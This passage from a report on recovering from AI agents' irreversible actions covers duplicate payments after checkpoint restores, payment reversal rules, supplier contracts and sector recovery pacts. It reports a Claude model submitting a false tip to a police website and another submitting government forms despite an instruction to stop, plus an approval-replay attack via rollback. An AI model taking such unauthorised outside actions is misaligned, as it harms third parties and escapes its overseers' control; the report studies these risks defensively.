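| Uncompensated residue | The agent drops a job after ordering specially cut pipe that the supplier won't take back |
| Premature effect | The agent promises a customer a discount before the manager decides, and the manager refuses |
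| Contaminated speculation | The agent tries two plans at once, and the plan it keeps relies on a van that the abandoned plan had reserved |
| Conflicting effects | Two agents send a supplier different delivery addresses for the same order |
| Phantom compensation | The agent withdraws an order, but the supplier has already bought steel for it |

The three anomalies at the top all begin with a call whose outcome is unknown. Retrying risks a duplicate payment, assuming success risks a missing payment, and requesting a refund risks an orphaned refund. If the agent drops the job, a payment that did go through becomes residue. Trofimov and Novikov argue that software on the caller's side cannot avoid this choice. The outside service has to help, for example by reliably reporting whether payment 5011 went through.

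They find three more limits of the same kind. First, if two agents take conflicting actions that nobody can undo, there is no general way to repair the result, so something has to put the actions in order beforehand. Second, software cannot withdraw an outsider's reaction, such as the steel purchase. Third, software cannot guarantee that two irreversible actions at different companies both happen or both fail, unless those companies let it prepare the actions first and confirm them afterwards. Atomix has the same limit. If it sends one of two emails and the other fails, it records the partial result for a person to handle.

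The agent systems in the comparison cover parts of the catalogue. Atomix covers the most, although some of its coverage depends on assumptions about the tools, and no system controls phantom compensation. The catalogue also leaves out mistakes of judgement, such as booking the wrong city, so it does not include the Dale merger. It is more useful for identifying what can go wrong while staff repair such a mistake.

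To see how much outside services now reveal about their tools, Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools on public servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. MCP lets providers label whether a tool only reads data, can destroy something, is safe to repeat or deals with the outside world. On 27 July 2026, 26.0% of the tools had none of these labels. Only 12.9% had a meaningful label for whether they were destructive, which does not apply to tools that only read data. One publisher supplied 45% of the tools, but excluding it hardly changed the 12.9% figure. Even complete labels would not show an agent how to check whether an action happened or how to reverse it.

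### When a restoration repeats a payment

Restoring a system can itself cause new effects outside the organization. The distributor's copy from 2 March does not contain the payment runs of 6, 13 and 20 March. If staff reopen the ledger from that copy on Friday 27 March and re-enter the missing invoices, the ledger will show thousands of paid invoices as unpaid, and that day's run will pay them again. Before running any payments after a restoration, staff have to load the bank's record of payments already made.

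Agents can also make this mistake on their own. Many agent programs save checkpoints so that an agent can return to an earlier point after a failure. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent makes up a reference number and the transfer goes through. A receipt service that Bob controls then returns a faulty reply that crashes the agent. The program restores the checkpoint from before the transfer, and the agent, with no memory of the transfer, pays Bob again.

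Banks and payment companies usually guard against duplicate payments with an idempotency key, a reference that identifies one intended payment. If a second request arrives with the same key, the bank does not pay again. Conventional programs send the same key when they retry, but a language model writes its request afresh each time and may generate a new key. In tests with the model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank, all ten agents that returned to a checkpoint repeated the transfer, while none of the ten that ran without a restoration did.

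The problem would not show up in the bank's records either, because each transfer has its own reference and looks legitimate. Zheng and colleagues found user reports of related problems, such as repeated tool calls, for all 12 agent programs they surveyed.

Restoring an agent to an earlier state can also let it reuse an approval. In the paper's second scenario, a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data, and the agent deletes it. A dishonest employee then returns the agent to the moment after the approval and uses the same approval to delete another customer's data. The second deletion worked in both attempts when the server checked only whether the approval was genuine. It failed every time when the server kept a list of used approvals.

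Zheng and colleagues propose a fix, ACRFence, that would record every irreversible call outside the agent. After a restoration, a small model would compare each new request with the record. If the amount and recipient matched an earlier payment, the system would return the old result without paying again. If they differed, it would block the request until somebody confirmed it was new. Zheng and colleagues have neither built nor tested ACRFence, and they warn that the comparing model could misjudge a request or be deliberately tricked.

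The distributor can get most of the benefit with ordinary software. The program that sends payments to the bank should create the key from the supplier number and invoice number, so that every attempt to pay an invoice has the same key however many times anyone restores the agent. Some providers keep keys only for a short time. Stripe, a payment company, may delete them after 24 hours, so they might not prevent a duplicate payment after a restoration 24 days later. The distributor therefore needs its own list of paid invoices, stored outside the database that staff restore.

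Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* that after a timeout a payment may have failed, gone through or still be in progress. Even if the bank has no record of the payment, one may appear minutes later. Sending the payment again with the original request's idempotency key is safe if the bank still recognizes that key. Otherwise the agent should wait until the bank's longest processing time has passed and ask again, or hand the case to a person, and continue unrelated work in the meantime.

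They tested this on 58 pairs of runs with small models, giving the model a planning program's advice on the next step in one run of each pair. The models finished 30 tasks with evidence that everything was in order when they had the advice, and nine when they didn't. The planner relied on a supplied description of how each service might behave, including possible delays, and a real firm would have to write that description itself. In a separate test without language models, the planner and a set of simple fixed rules each completed 28 of 37 cases. A one-page rule for timeouts may therefore be enough for the distributor.

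### Time limits in finance

Payment systems have had rules for decades about who may undo a transfer and for how long, and these rules vary by type of payment.

| Type of payment or trade | Who can undo it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary US bank transfer (ACH) | Sender, for certain errors | Five banking days after settlement |
| Direct debit in the euro payment area | Paying customer, without giving a reason | Eight weeks |
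| Euro transfer to a wrong account | Recipient has to agree | Sender can ask for 13 months |
| US wire through Fedwire | Recipient has to agree | Final at once |
| US share trade at an absurd price | The exchange | Request normally within 30 minutes |

The errors that justify reversing an ACH transfer include a duplicate, a wrong amount and a wrong recipient. If each of the three payment runs included an ACH transfer to the wrong Dale, and each transfer settled on the following Monday, the window for reversing the first would have closed on 16 March and the second on 23 March. When Dale Valves phoned on 26 March, the distributor would have had until 30 March to reverse the third. Even a reversal sent in time can fail, because the recipient's bank may return it if the account is empty or closed.

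Wires are different because banks use them when the recipient needs certainty. Once the Federal Reserve credits the recipient's bank, the payment is final, a rule called settlement finality. A bank that receives $10 million in the morning may pay it out by noon. If the sender could take the money back in the afternoon, the receiving bank might be unable to cover its own payments, and the problem could spread to other banks. The European Union's Settlement Finality Directive of 1998 protects payments in designated systems even if the sending bank then becomes insolvent.

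Even after a payment is final, the sender can sometimes get the money back, but this can take years. In August 2020, Citibank accidentally sent almost $900 million of its own money to the lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. Some lenders refused to return about $500 million. A court sided with them in 2021, but Citibank won on appeal in September 2022.

Stock exchanges can cancel trades, but they seldom do so to rescue the firm that made the mistake. On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital started using new trading software that a technician had failed to install on one of eight servers. An old, unused function on that server began sending orders without stopping. According to a 2013 order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the system made more than four million trades in 154 stocks within 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and Knight lost more than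 $460 million.

Knight's staff also tried a rollback without knowing which version of the software contained the fault. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly, which activated the old function on those servers too and made the losses worse.

After a sudden market crash in May 2010, the exchanges had agreed on fixed limits for cancelling trades. If an event affected at least 20 stocks, they would cancel only trades priced at least 30% away from a reference price. In Knight's case, trades in only six stocks qualified, and the rest stood. The rule was strict because the people on the other side of those trades had relied on them, and some had already resold the shares. Since 2013, US exchanges have also used price bands that block most trades at extreme prices.

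### Sixty wrong payments

Suppose an agent's error produces 60 wrong payments of $2,000 each, $120,000 in all. When staff discover the error, 50 payments are in a file the firm has not yet sent to the bank, seven are ACH transfers the firm can still reverse, and three are wires.

Staff should first stop the file, which saves $100,000 and which they can do without anyone's permission. Then they should ask the bank to reverse the seven ACH transfers and give it the reference for each. Returning the three wires requires the recipients' consent, so staff should ask the bank to request a return and phone the recipients themselves the same day, before anyone spends the money.

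Suppose nine in ten reversals succeed and seven in ten recipients agree to return money when asked. The firm then expects to lose 10% of the $14,000 it tries to reverse and 30% of the $6,000 it asks recipients to return, or $3,200 in total. It would expect to lose more if it discovered the error later.

| Discovery | Still at the firm | Reversible | Consent needed | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
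| Before the file goes out | 50 | 7 | 3 | $3,200 |
| Next day, after the file goes out by ACH | 0 | 57 | 3 | $13,200 |
| After the reversal window closes | 0 | 0 | 60 | $36,000 |

Staff should contact the bank before restoring the ledger, because a restoration could remove the references they need. The ten payments that left the firm also have to stay in the ledger, since they happened. Accountants record $20,000 as money that the ten recipients owe, reduce that figure as the money comes back, and write off whatever is not returned. They can delete the 50 held payments from the file, but the log should still show that the agent created them.

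The organization also risks recovering the same payment twice. If a recipient sends back $2,000 while the bank is reversing the transfer, the recipient ends up $2,000 short. This is a version of the orphaned compensation in Trofimov and Novikov's list. Staff should choose one way to recover each payment and tell the recipient which one it is.

### A false tip to the police

An action outside the organization need not involve money, and the recipient may be the last to learn that a program took it. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that one page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model filled in the page's form, indicating that it might have information about one of the cases.

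Anthropic found the tip about two months later and told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the model sent it. The tip had been marked as spam, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), so it probably took up little of the detectives' time. The police still called the delay "unacceptable" and pointed out that their cases involve real victims and grieving families.

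Resetting the test would not have recalled the tip, and running it again might have sent another. The only way to offset the tip was to warn the police, which Anthropic could do only after somebody noticed it. If a detective had acted on the tip in August, a warning in October would have come too late to spare them the work.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website as one of four kinds of unintended action. Some cases involved websites of federal, state and local agencies, and Anthropic says it notified each agency. In another incident that Anderson describes, a model was supposed to stop before submitting forms on a government website but submitted them anyway. An instruction to stop is therefore a weaker safeguard than software that blocks the submission.

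Anthropic considers the real-world impact of the cases minimal, but it has suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This blocks all such actions, but it also means testing models on a less realistic web. The distributor cannot cut its agent off from suppliers, but it can let the agent fill in outside forms and have a person submit them.

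## Agreements with suppliers and across a sector

PocketOS got its data back even though Railway had never promised to use its own copies to restore it. A firm that wants to count on such help needs the promise in writing. The distributor needs to settle this with two suppliers, the company that hosts its accounting software and the company that sells it the agent. The agent company rents the underlying model from an AI developer, so it can promise only what the developer allows.

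### What to ask a supplier for

Hosting contracts usually guarantee uptime. A 99.9% guarantee allows about 43 minutes of outage in a 30-day month, and the customer gets a credit if the service is down for longer. The ledger was running throughout the 24 days of the Dale merger, so the distributor would have received no credit.

A more useful promise is a maximum time for loading a chosen old copy beside the live database, without overwriting it. Even a four-hour limit can be too slow for a ledger with a recovery time of eight hours, because searching 90 daily copies can take seven loads, or 28 hours. Direct access to the copies therefore helps more than a fast help desk. The distributor should ask for a nightly export to storage that it controls, in a format that other programs can open. It should also ask which copies the supplier keeps for its own use and how to request one.

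The distributor needs logs from both suppliers. The accounting company should hand over the change log, with old and new values, within a day of a request. The agent company has the session records, the tool calls, the agent's memory and the instructions in force on the day of the error. If it regards its instructions as a trade secret, it and the distributor can name an independent reviewer in advance. Both companies should stop deleting old records as soon as the distributor reports an incident.

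A newer model can do worse on business tasks, as Toloka's tests showed, so the distributor could ask for 30 days' notice of model changes and the right to stay on the old version during that time. The agent company should pass on the developer's retirement notices within a few days of receiving them. A developer can also change a service without telling anyone, so the distributor should run the same 300 test invoices through the agent every week. If the error rate rose from 1% to 5%, mistakes would rise from about three to about 15, which is easy to notice.

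Software contracts commonly cap the supplier's liability at the last twelve months' fees and exclude indirect losses. If the agent costs $1,500 a month, the cap is $18,000. Checking all 7,000 invoices posted since the merger would take 350 hours and cost $14,000 at $40 an hour, not including the misdirected payments. Lawyers could dispute whether a payment to the wrong Dale is an indirect loss, so the contract should define such payments as direct losses and set an hourly rate for repair work. The supplier will probably ask for something in return, such as a commitment from the customer to keep human approval switched on for bank account changes.

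In the European Union, Article 30 of DORA makes some of these terms compulsory when financial firms buy technology services. The supplier must help with any incident related to its service, either free or at a price set beforehand. The contract must also ensure that the firm gets its data back in an accessible format if the supplier becomes insolvent or closes the service. Contracts for services that support critical functions must also include measurable performance targets and rights of inspection and audit.

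Smaller customers often have less influence over contract terms. *New York puts bank boards on the hook for vendor tech* (Pape, 2026) reports a survey in which only 58% of community and midsize banks had the right to audit their IT provider. Many banks could not say what software the provider runs. If banks struggle to get these terms, a pipe distributor will probably have to sign a standard contract, so it can choose among suppliers by what their contracts already include.

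MHA's *Bolstering resilience*, an accountancy firm's summary of UK practice, lists what financial firms do when a supplier cannot give enough assurance. They can prepare to switch to another supplier or their own systems, set up manual workarounds, learn to restore the service themselves after the supplier loses the data, or require the supplier to build its own resilience. The distributor has no power to require this of its supplier, but it can restore the service in a basic form if it has the nightly export and a spare machine to open it on.

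### Insurance and the temptation to be careless

Cyber insurance commonly pays to restore data after an attack, and some policies also cover system failures. The Dale merger fits neither description well, because the agent used its own valid credentials and the software worked as designed. Some insurers have begun to exclude losses caused by AI. The distributor should describe the merger to its insurer in writing and ask whether the policy would pay for the repair work and the lost money.

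Insurance also faces the old objection of moral hazard, that people take less care when somebody else bears the loss. Rollback has the same problem. If a bank will always reverse an agent's wrong payments, the agent's owner has less reason to watch it and its developer has less reason to build good controls, and the bank pays for their carelessness. One proposed remedy is to give users access to rollback only if they pay a premium, a deductible (the first part of each loss) or a co-payment (a share of each loss), as with insurance.

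An example shows how large the deductible has to be. The distributor approves about 250 bank account changes a year. At five minutes each, that takes about 21 hours and costs about $830. Suppose a wrong change costs $20,000, and the yearly chance of one is 20% without approval and 2% with it. Approval prevents an expected loss of 0.18 × $20,000, or $3,600 a year, so it is worth doing.

With full cover, however, the insurer gets the whole $3,600 benefit and the distributor saves money by dropping the approvals. A deductible of D makes approval worthwhile again if

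0.18 × D > $830

which means a deductible of at least about $4,600. A deductible of $2,000 would leave the firm better off without the approvals. A 25% co-payment works, because the firm would bear $5,000 of each loss. A flat premium does nothing, since the firm pays it however careless it is, but an insurer could charge less to firms that can prove they approve every change.

A firm that expects to pay a deductible, say the first $5,000 of a loss, may correct its ledger without telling the bank, even though the bank could have reversed a payment if it had known in time. A deductible charged to the customer also gives the agent's developer no reason to improve the agent, so the supply contract has to provide one, for example by making the developer pay part of the deductible.

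Moral hazard is a weak objection to keeping good backups. A firm that restores its own ledger still pays for the search, the checking and the re-entry, so it has good reason to avoid errors. The objection is much stronger when a bank, merchant or payment recipient bears the cost instead.

### Sheltered Harbor

An insurer pays money and a supplier can restore only its own systems, so a firm whose systems and backups all fail at once may need another firm to do some of its work. In a mutual-aid pact, organizations in a sector promise each other help or stand-in services after a failure. US banks and brokerages created one called Sheltered Harbor.

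The idea came from an attack on the film company Sony Pictures in November 2014. According to Sheltered Harbor's presentation *Norges Overview Deck* (2025), the attack disabled all of Sony's critical systems, including its backups, and Sony needed 27 days to restore basic operations. In 2015 the financial industry and the US Treasury simulated the same attack on banks and concluded that if one bank lost its records, customers might lose confidence in the others. Banks, trade associations and clearing houses then founded Sheltered Harbor as a non-profit subsidiary of the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC), through which financial firms exchange warnings about cyber threats.

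InvestmentNews' *Wall Street aims to protect 401(k)s from hacking nightmare* (2018) describes an arrangement that began as a buddy system, in which about 50 member firms paired off and each promised to take over its partner's accounts in an emergency. Because all of them stored account data in the same format, a bank could load its partner's data on its own network and give customers access within about 24 hours. Checking and savings accounts were fairly simple to move, but brokerage accounts were harder because firms buy and sell securities for clients in different ways. A company with both kinds of business might have needed two partners.

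The later version has four parts, which the American Bankers Association, or ABA, described before the scheme's recent changes.

1. **Nightly vaulting.** Each institution copies its critical customer account data every night, in the common format, into an encrypted vault. Nobody can alter the vault's contents, and it is separate from the institution's own systems and backups.
2. **A resilience plan.** The institution decides in advance who may activate the arrangement and what staff then do.
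3. **A restoration platform.** The institution chooses a system that can load the vaulted data and serve customers while it repairs its own. A partner bank can provide this, and so can a company that processes accounts for banks.
4. **Certification.** An independent auditor checks that the institution meets the standard.

According to Keenan (2017), in *How 'Sheltered Harbor' Provides Safety from the Cyber Storm*, each bank owns and manages its own vault, which contains the accounts, balances and enough transaction history to do the next day's business. No central store holds everyone's data. Small banks had objected that they couldn't afford outside audits, and the early design let banks certify themselves. Independent audits later replaced self-certification, which made the certificate more useful to anyone who has to rely on another bank's vault.

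Activation is a last resort. If the institution's ordinary recovery plans miss their targets, it issues a warning, authorizes activation and loads the vaulted data while the main repair continues.

By June 2025, the date of the last published totals, Sheltered Harbor reported more than 150 participants, which held about 72% of US deposit accounts and 70% of retail brokerage assets. According to FS-ISAC's *Sheltered Harbor Announces Planned Wind-Down*, the board has approved closing the organization and transferring its key assets to FS-ISAC. The specification, formerly available only to participants, will be open to all FS-ISAC members, which number more than 5,000 firms in 75 countries according to FS-ISAC's *2025 Year in Review* (2026). The wind-down notice does not mention who will certify firms that follow the standard.

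### What the vault restores

Sheltered Harbor deliberately restores very little. In *The Best Defense is a Plan C* (2020), Recalde, then the organization's president, writes that almost every institution must keep letting customers see their balances and reach at least some of their money. Loans, new accounts and other services wait for the main repair.

A limit on withdrawals also protects the bank. Suppose the vault shows 1,000 in an account at midnight, the customer spends 700 in the morning, and the systems fail at noon. A partner working from the vault would still see 1,000. If it paid out the full amount, the bank would lose 700.

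Some executives quoted by InvestmentNews saw the scheme mainly as a way to help regulators wind up a bank after an attack. Trey Maust, then the scheme's new chief executive, said it did not address the operational resilience of member firms. So even a certified bank needs its own copies, logs and recovery plans.

Like any locked copy, the vault preserves silent corruption along with good data. If the bank from the earlier example saves account A to the vault with the agent's wrong credit of 400, a partner that loads that file will let the customer spend money that belongs to the bank.

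The Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), in which UK financial firms work on resilience together, made the same point in its January 2025 advice on cloud-hosted vaults. Elastio, which sells tools for scanning backups, quotes the advice at length in its article *CMORG*. The group requires firms to check the integrity of data before securing it, and concedes that a vault "would not help" once somebody has damaged or manipulated the data.

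The ransomware scan that Elastio recommends would not find the 400, so the bank has to reconcile the day's entries with an outside record, such as the payment network's list of credits, before it fills the vault each night.

### Market operators and the two-hour target

*Cyber Threats and Data Recovery Challenges for FMIs* (2021) examines the same problem for financial market infrastructures (FMIs), the systems on which banks settle payments and trades, and rejects buddy systems for them. The Industry Working Group that produced it was made up of companies and central banks that run these systems, and included representatives of the clearing houses DTCC and LCH, the settlement company Euroclear and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. International guidance had suggested that operators consider moving critical work to a technically different system or to a partner.

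The operators accepted that this could be effective but judged it impractical. The partners would need contracts and data-sharing agreements that satisfy every regulator involved. They would have to build two systems that process every transaction identically, and keep them that way through every later change. Each system would have its own vulnerabilities, and customers would have to be able to move between them without noticing.

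These objections are weaker against Sheltered Harbor because its partners do much less. A bank can display a balance and pay out some cash without copying the whole of the other bank's business, but a substitute settlement system would need to copy everything because participants need the final result of every trade. DTCC's *Large Scale Cyber Attacks on the Financial System* proposes arrangements that would let institutions continue critical operations when they or a partner suffer an outage. Those arrangements also depend on choosing a small enough set of operations.

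The second disagreement was about speed. Regulators' guidance sets a target of two hours for resuming critical operations. The Industry Working Group kept this as an aim but warned that operators repairing corrupted data must trade speed against accuracy. Some operators can reopen with data missing or while staff are still comparing earlier transactions, but others must wait until every record agrees. Operators who hurry may also restart before they have removed the cause of the corruption. The group thought recovering on the same day was more realistic for damage confined to one data centre.

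The distributor's case supports this, because the search for its last good copy would have used up the two hours long before any repair could start.

The group recommends that operators agree on restore points with their participants beforehand, so that everyone knows which moment to return to and can start comparing records immediately. The operators added that they may need to choose a different point during an incident, depending on the circumstances. After ransomware locks the data, for example, the latest usable copy may be better than an agreed point earlier in the day, because it preserves more completed transactions.

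### The operators' list of tools

The Industry Working Group sorted data into four types (system settings, program code, transactions and reference data such as prices) and listed tools for each. It looked at limited incidents and extreme ones, in which the damage reaches every data centre. It listed eight ways to recover transaction data. The limits in the right-hand column matter most in extreme incidents.

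| Tool | Main limit |
|---|---|
| Correct the data in place | May work less well once damage has spread |
| Enter correcting or reversing transactions | Large volumes, and some settled trades are final |
| Switch to the live system at a backup site | Replication may have copied the corruption there |
| Copy data back from the backup site | Replication may have copied the corruption there |
| Load an internal backup | Online copies may all be damaged |
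| Load a write-once copy from outside | Hard to connect without letting corruption in |
| Use records held by participants or network operators | Participants differ in what they can supply |
| Use a partner operator or a different kind of system | Cost and complexity |

The list also includes four tools for comparing the recovered data with a trusted outside copy, network operators' records, participants' records or a log of events. Four more replay missing transactions. Participants can resend them, or the operator can repeat them from its own store or get them from a partner or a different kind of system. No single tool covered every case, and the operators had not adopted many of the tools they thought might work in an extreme incident.

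Using participants' records is the most interesting option for a firm without a partner, because nobody has to build a second system. The operators agreed that in the worst case they would load an old copy and ask the whole market to help reconstruct the business day. They disliked this plan because an operator may have thousands of clients, and some cannot resend transactions that their own systems have already processed. The group suggested letting clients resubmit selected transactions, such as everything from one client or one period, and updating positions from the reports that the operator had already sent to clients.

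If the distributor lost a month of its ledger, it could ask its suppliers for statements and use the invoice numbers to avoid posting the same invoice twice. Suppliers with unpaid invoices have a good reason to answer quickly, but those the distributor has overpaid have less, so it should check their accounts against the bank's records first.

Participants' records are also a weaker check if the operator's errors have already reached them. The Industry Working Group warned that fast connections between firms can spread corrupted data to the sources an operator would use to correct it. For example, a customer that downloads a distributor's price list every night also copies any errors in it.

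### Disconnecting and reconnecting

Firms that exchange data therefore need a procedure for disconnecting a partner whose records are corrupted and for reconnecting it later. The operators complained in 2021 that reconnecting was the harder decision and that nobody had settled who should make it. Two US financial industry bodies had published a procedure in 2020 with five steps: assess, remediate, assure, reconnect and recover. SIFMA and FSSCC's *Reconnection Framework* (2025) updates that procedure. The G7 Cyber Expert Group's *Reconnection Framework Best Practice Technical Annex* (2026) builds on this and on CMORG's work, and adds an initial disconnection phase. It sets no regulatory requirements, and its phases can overlap.

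Suppose the distributor belongs to a buying group, which pools its members' purchases to negotiate discounts. Each night the distributor sends the group its purchase totals by supplier. From 2 March, the total for Dale Valve Services wrongly included purchases from Dale Valves. The group had received 24 wrong files by the time staff discovered the merger.

In phase 0, disconnection, the buying group can switch off the systems that exchange data, remove the distributor's access, or leave everything connected and only stop the traffic. Pausing the nightly file is enough here, and email should stay open because the two firms need to talk. One reason the annex gives for disconnecting is that further transactions can make it harder to compare the records later. Security staff may cut a connection in an emergency, but the managers responsible for the business usually decide whether to reconnect.

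In phase 1, assessment, the distributor tells its partners when the error happened, how it was discovered, what it affected, what staff have done and what remains to be done. It should also tell them whether its backups are damaged. If an agent caused the error, the distributor should also give the agent's version and the range of suspect runs, so that a partner using the same product can check its own records.

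In phase 2, remediation, staff list the sources they trust, restore the records and test them at each stage. They also identify corrupt transactions and contact the partners who received them. The buying group needs corrected totals for all 24 files, because a correct file on the 25th night would not replace the old figures in its reports.

Phase 3, assurance, ends with a written statement, signed by the person accountable for security, that the organization is ready to reconnect. The statement should list anything unfinished, and partners should be able to challenge it. This part of the annex is written for attacks, where evicting the intruder removes the cause. A model that merged two suppliers' records, however, may do so again. The distributor's statement should therefore describe how staff cleaned the agent's memory, which instructions they changed and how many times they repeated the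 original task without an error.

In phase 4, staff reconnect a few partners first. They set aside pending and future-dated transactions, resolve mismatches, and send low-value test transactions with current dates. They test in a separate system before using the real one outside working hours. The distributor could pay $1 to Dale Valves' restored account and phone to ask whether it arrived. The same check on 2 March would have exposed the merger on the first day. If the tests succeed, staff increase traffic in stages, starting with the most important partners, and monitor it more closely for an agreed time.

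In phase 5, recovery, the partners remove the remaining barriers, and the distributor informs everyone the error affected further along. This includes any supplier that gave the buying group a discount based on the inflated total.

### A pact among twenty distributors

Electricity companies lend one another staff rather than stand-in systems. US utilities have long sent repair crews to one another after storms, and their cyber mutual assistance program extends the practice to computer incidents. Members can ask one another for staff, expertise or equipment. Joining is voluntary, members can decline a request, and they sign a confidentiality agreement before any incident.

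Borrowed staff would be useful after an agent's errors, because checking records is often the slow part of a recovery. If 19 other distributors each lent one bookkeeper, the bookkeepers could check the 7,000 invoices posted during the Dale merger in a little over two days. But they would see a competitor's prices, so the members would need strict confidentiality terms and legal advice on competition law, or they could choose partners who sell in different regions.

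The value of such a pact depends on how often members need help at the same time. Suppose twenty distributors each have a 2% chance a year of an error they cannot repair alone. If the risks are independent, then

P(two or more need help) = 1 − 0.98^20 − 20 × 0.02 × 0.98^19 ≈ 1 − 0.668 − 0.272 = 0.060

or 6% a year. Even that overstates the difficulty. The two incidents would have to overlap to compete for the same helpers, and if each lasts two weeks, the chance of an overlap is only about 0.6%. Eighteen healthy members could probably help both firms anyway.

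Now suppose all twenty use agents built on the same model, and a fault in the model causes all the risk.

| Source of each firm's 2% risk | One firm needs help | Two or more need help | All twenty need help together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 27.2% | 6.0% | Practically never |
| A quarter from a shared model | 22.4% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| All from a shared model | 0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

The average number of firms needing help is the same in every row, about 0.4 a year, and the chance that two or more need it at once even falls as the shared risk grows. But a pact is useless when all its members fail at once, and in the bottom row it never helps anyone. In the middle row, when one member needs help, there is a one-in-four chance that the other nineteen need it too.

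Sharing one model also weakens the buddy system. If ten pairs have independent risks, the chance that both partners in some pair fail in the same year is about 0.4%. If they all share one model, the chance is 2%.

Firms that use different models may still share accounting software, a cloud provider or an agent company, any of which could cause the same error at all of them. The Industry Working Group warned about shared key suppliers in 2021, and risks from critical technology providers were the top concern that members raised with FS-ISAC's new chief executive in late 2025. A pact should therefore ask each member to list its model, version, software and hosting company, and pair firms that have little in common. Members on the same model can also stagger their upgrades, with half waiting a month so that they can help the others if the new version has a fault.

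One advantage of a shared fault is that many people may notice it. Suppose a new model version starts merging similar suppliers at all twenty firms on the same day. If each firm would take 20 days on average to find the error, with independent, exponentially distributed delays, the first discovery comes after an average of one day (20 / 20). If the fault affects only five of the firms, the average is four days. A duty to warn the others within a day could therefore spare each firm, on average, more than two weeks of hidden damage.

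A firm can warn others only if it recognizes that its agent caused the error. A clerk who corrects one wrong bank account and moves on will not warn anyone. The warning can be short, giving the product, the model version and the type of mistake, and need not reveal any customer or price. FS-ISAC already holds calls for its members within hours of an incident announcement, though these calls are about cyber threats.

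Sheltered Harbor and the reconnection frameworks grew out of planning for cyberattacks, so a group that borrows from them to deal with AI agents has to adapt the terms. It needs a trigger that does not depend on an outage or an intruder, such as a confirmed error that affects more than 100 records. In September 2026 the ABA Banking Journal reported that six banks had released principles for building consumer and merchant trust in AI agents used in commerce. A recovery pact needs more specific commitments, such as how many staff each member will lend, for how long and at whose expense. A useful first step for the twenty distributors is probably the duty to warn, which costs almost nothing and still works when every member has the same problem.

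## Rehearsing a restoration

A firm can have locked copies, a good log and signed contracts and still fail to restore its records, because many faults stay hidden until somebody tries a restoration. Suppose a backup job has a 2% chance each month of breaking without raising an alarm. After a year without a test, the chance that the job is broken is 1 − 0.98^12, or about 22%. Testing every month keeps that chance from rising much above 2%.

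### Four backup methods at GitLab

On 31 January 2017, an engineer at GitLab was rebuilding a broken replica. The copying program seemed to hang, and the engineer suspected that an earlier attempt had left files in the way. According to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), the program normally waits without printing anything, but the company's instructions did not mention this. The engineer meant to delete the replica's database directory but deleted the main server's instead. The command removed about 300 GB before the engineer stopped it.

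GitLab had four ways of copying its data.

| Method | What the engineers found |
|---|---|
| Daily database dump, stored with Amazon | No files, because the dump program was older than the database software and stopped with an error |
| Daily disk snapshots in Microsoft's cloud | Never switched on for the database servers |
| Replica | Already wiped as part of the repair |
| Daily snapshot used to fill a test system | Working, but almost 24 hours old |

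The dump job had sent an email each time it failed, but the receiving mail server rejected the messages because they lacked the right signature. Most of the day's work was saved because an engineer happened to have taken an extra snapshot by hand about six hours earlier to prepare an experiment. Copying it back from the test system's slow disks took around 18 hours. GitLab permanently lost the database changes made since that snapshot, which affected roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

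GitLab's four recovery methods depended on one another. GitLab had left disk snapshots off because it assumed the other methods were enough, and repairing the replica had emptied it. Nobody was responsible for testing the dumps, although loading one would have exposed the problem at once. GitLab then started taking hourly snapshots and began work on automatic restoration tests and on naming an owner for data safety.

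### Atlassian's 883 sites

Atlassian, which makes project-tracking and documentation software, tested its backups and regularly restored data for single customers who had deleted it themselves. On 5 April 2022, its engineers ran a script to remove an old app from customers' sites, each of which holds all the products a customer uses there. According to Atlassian (2022), the team that requested the removal had supplied the IDs of whole sites instead of the app's IDs, and the deletion interface accepted either without a warning. Within 23 minutes, the script had deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers.

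The engineers had tested the script first, but neither test revealed the error. The wrong identifiers did not exist in the test system, and a run on 30 real sites worked because it used identifiers from an earlier, correct list. Monitoring raised no alarm because the deletions went through the standard workflow, as an agent's errors usually do, so the engineers first learned of the problem from a customer's support ticket.

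Atlassian met its recovery point objective of one hour. It restored most customers to five minutes before the deletion. An audit later found that some databases for 57 customers had been restored to an earlier point, and Atlassian then recovered the missing data. But it missed its recovery time objective, and some customers waited up to 14 days.

The company knew how to restore one site, but not how to restore hundreds into a system that other customers were using. Its first method created a new site for each deleted one, in about 70 steps. The new sites had new identifiers, so staff had to replace the old identifiers wherever other systems had stored them. Restoring a batch of sites took about 48 hours, and the whole job would have taken three weeks. After four days, engineers proposed a method that kept the old identifiers, had just over 30 steps and took about 12 hours per site. More than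 450 support engineers then helped check the restored sites.

The script had also deleted contact details for many of the affected customers. Those customers could not use the normal support form, which requires a valid site address, and Atlassian took days to rebuild its contact list. A firm should therefore keep customer contact details outside the system it may have to restore.

Atlassian promised to regularly practice restoring all products for a large set of sites. In an August 2022 update, it repeated its plan to automate such restorations, and in November it announced that it would introduce delayed deletion for whole sites.

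### The European Central Bank's stress test

Supervisors have started to ask banks for evidence that they can restore their records. In 2024, the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, tested 109 of them on a scenario in which all preventive measures had failed and a cyberattack had badly damaged the databases of each bank's core systems. According to the ECB (2024), all of them answered a questionnaire and submitted documents. Only 28 also had to run an actual recovery test and prove that it had worked, and supervisors visited those banks on site.

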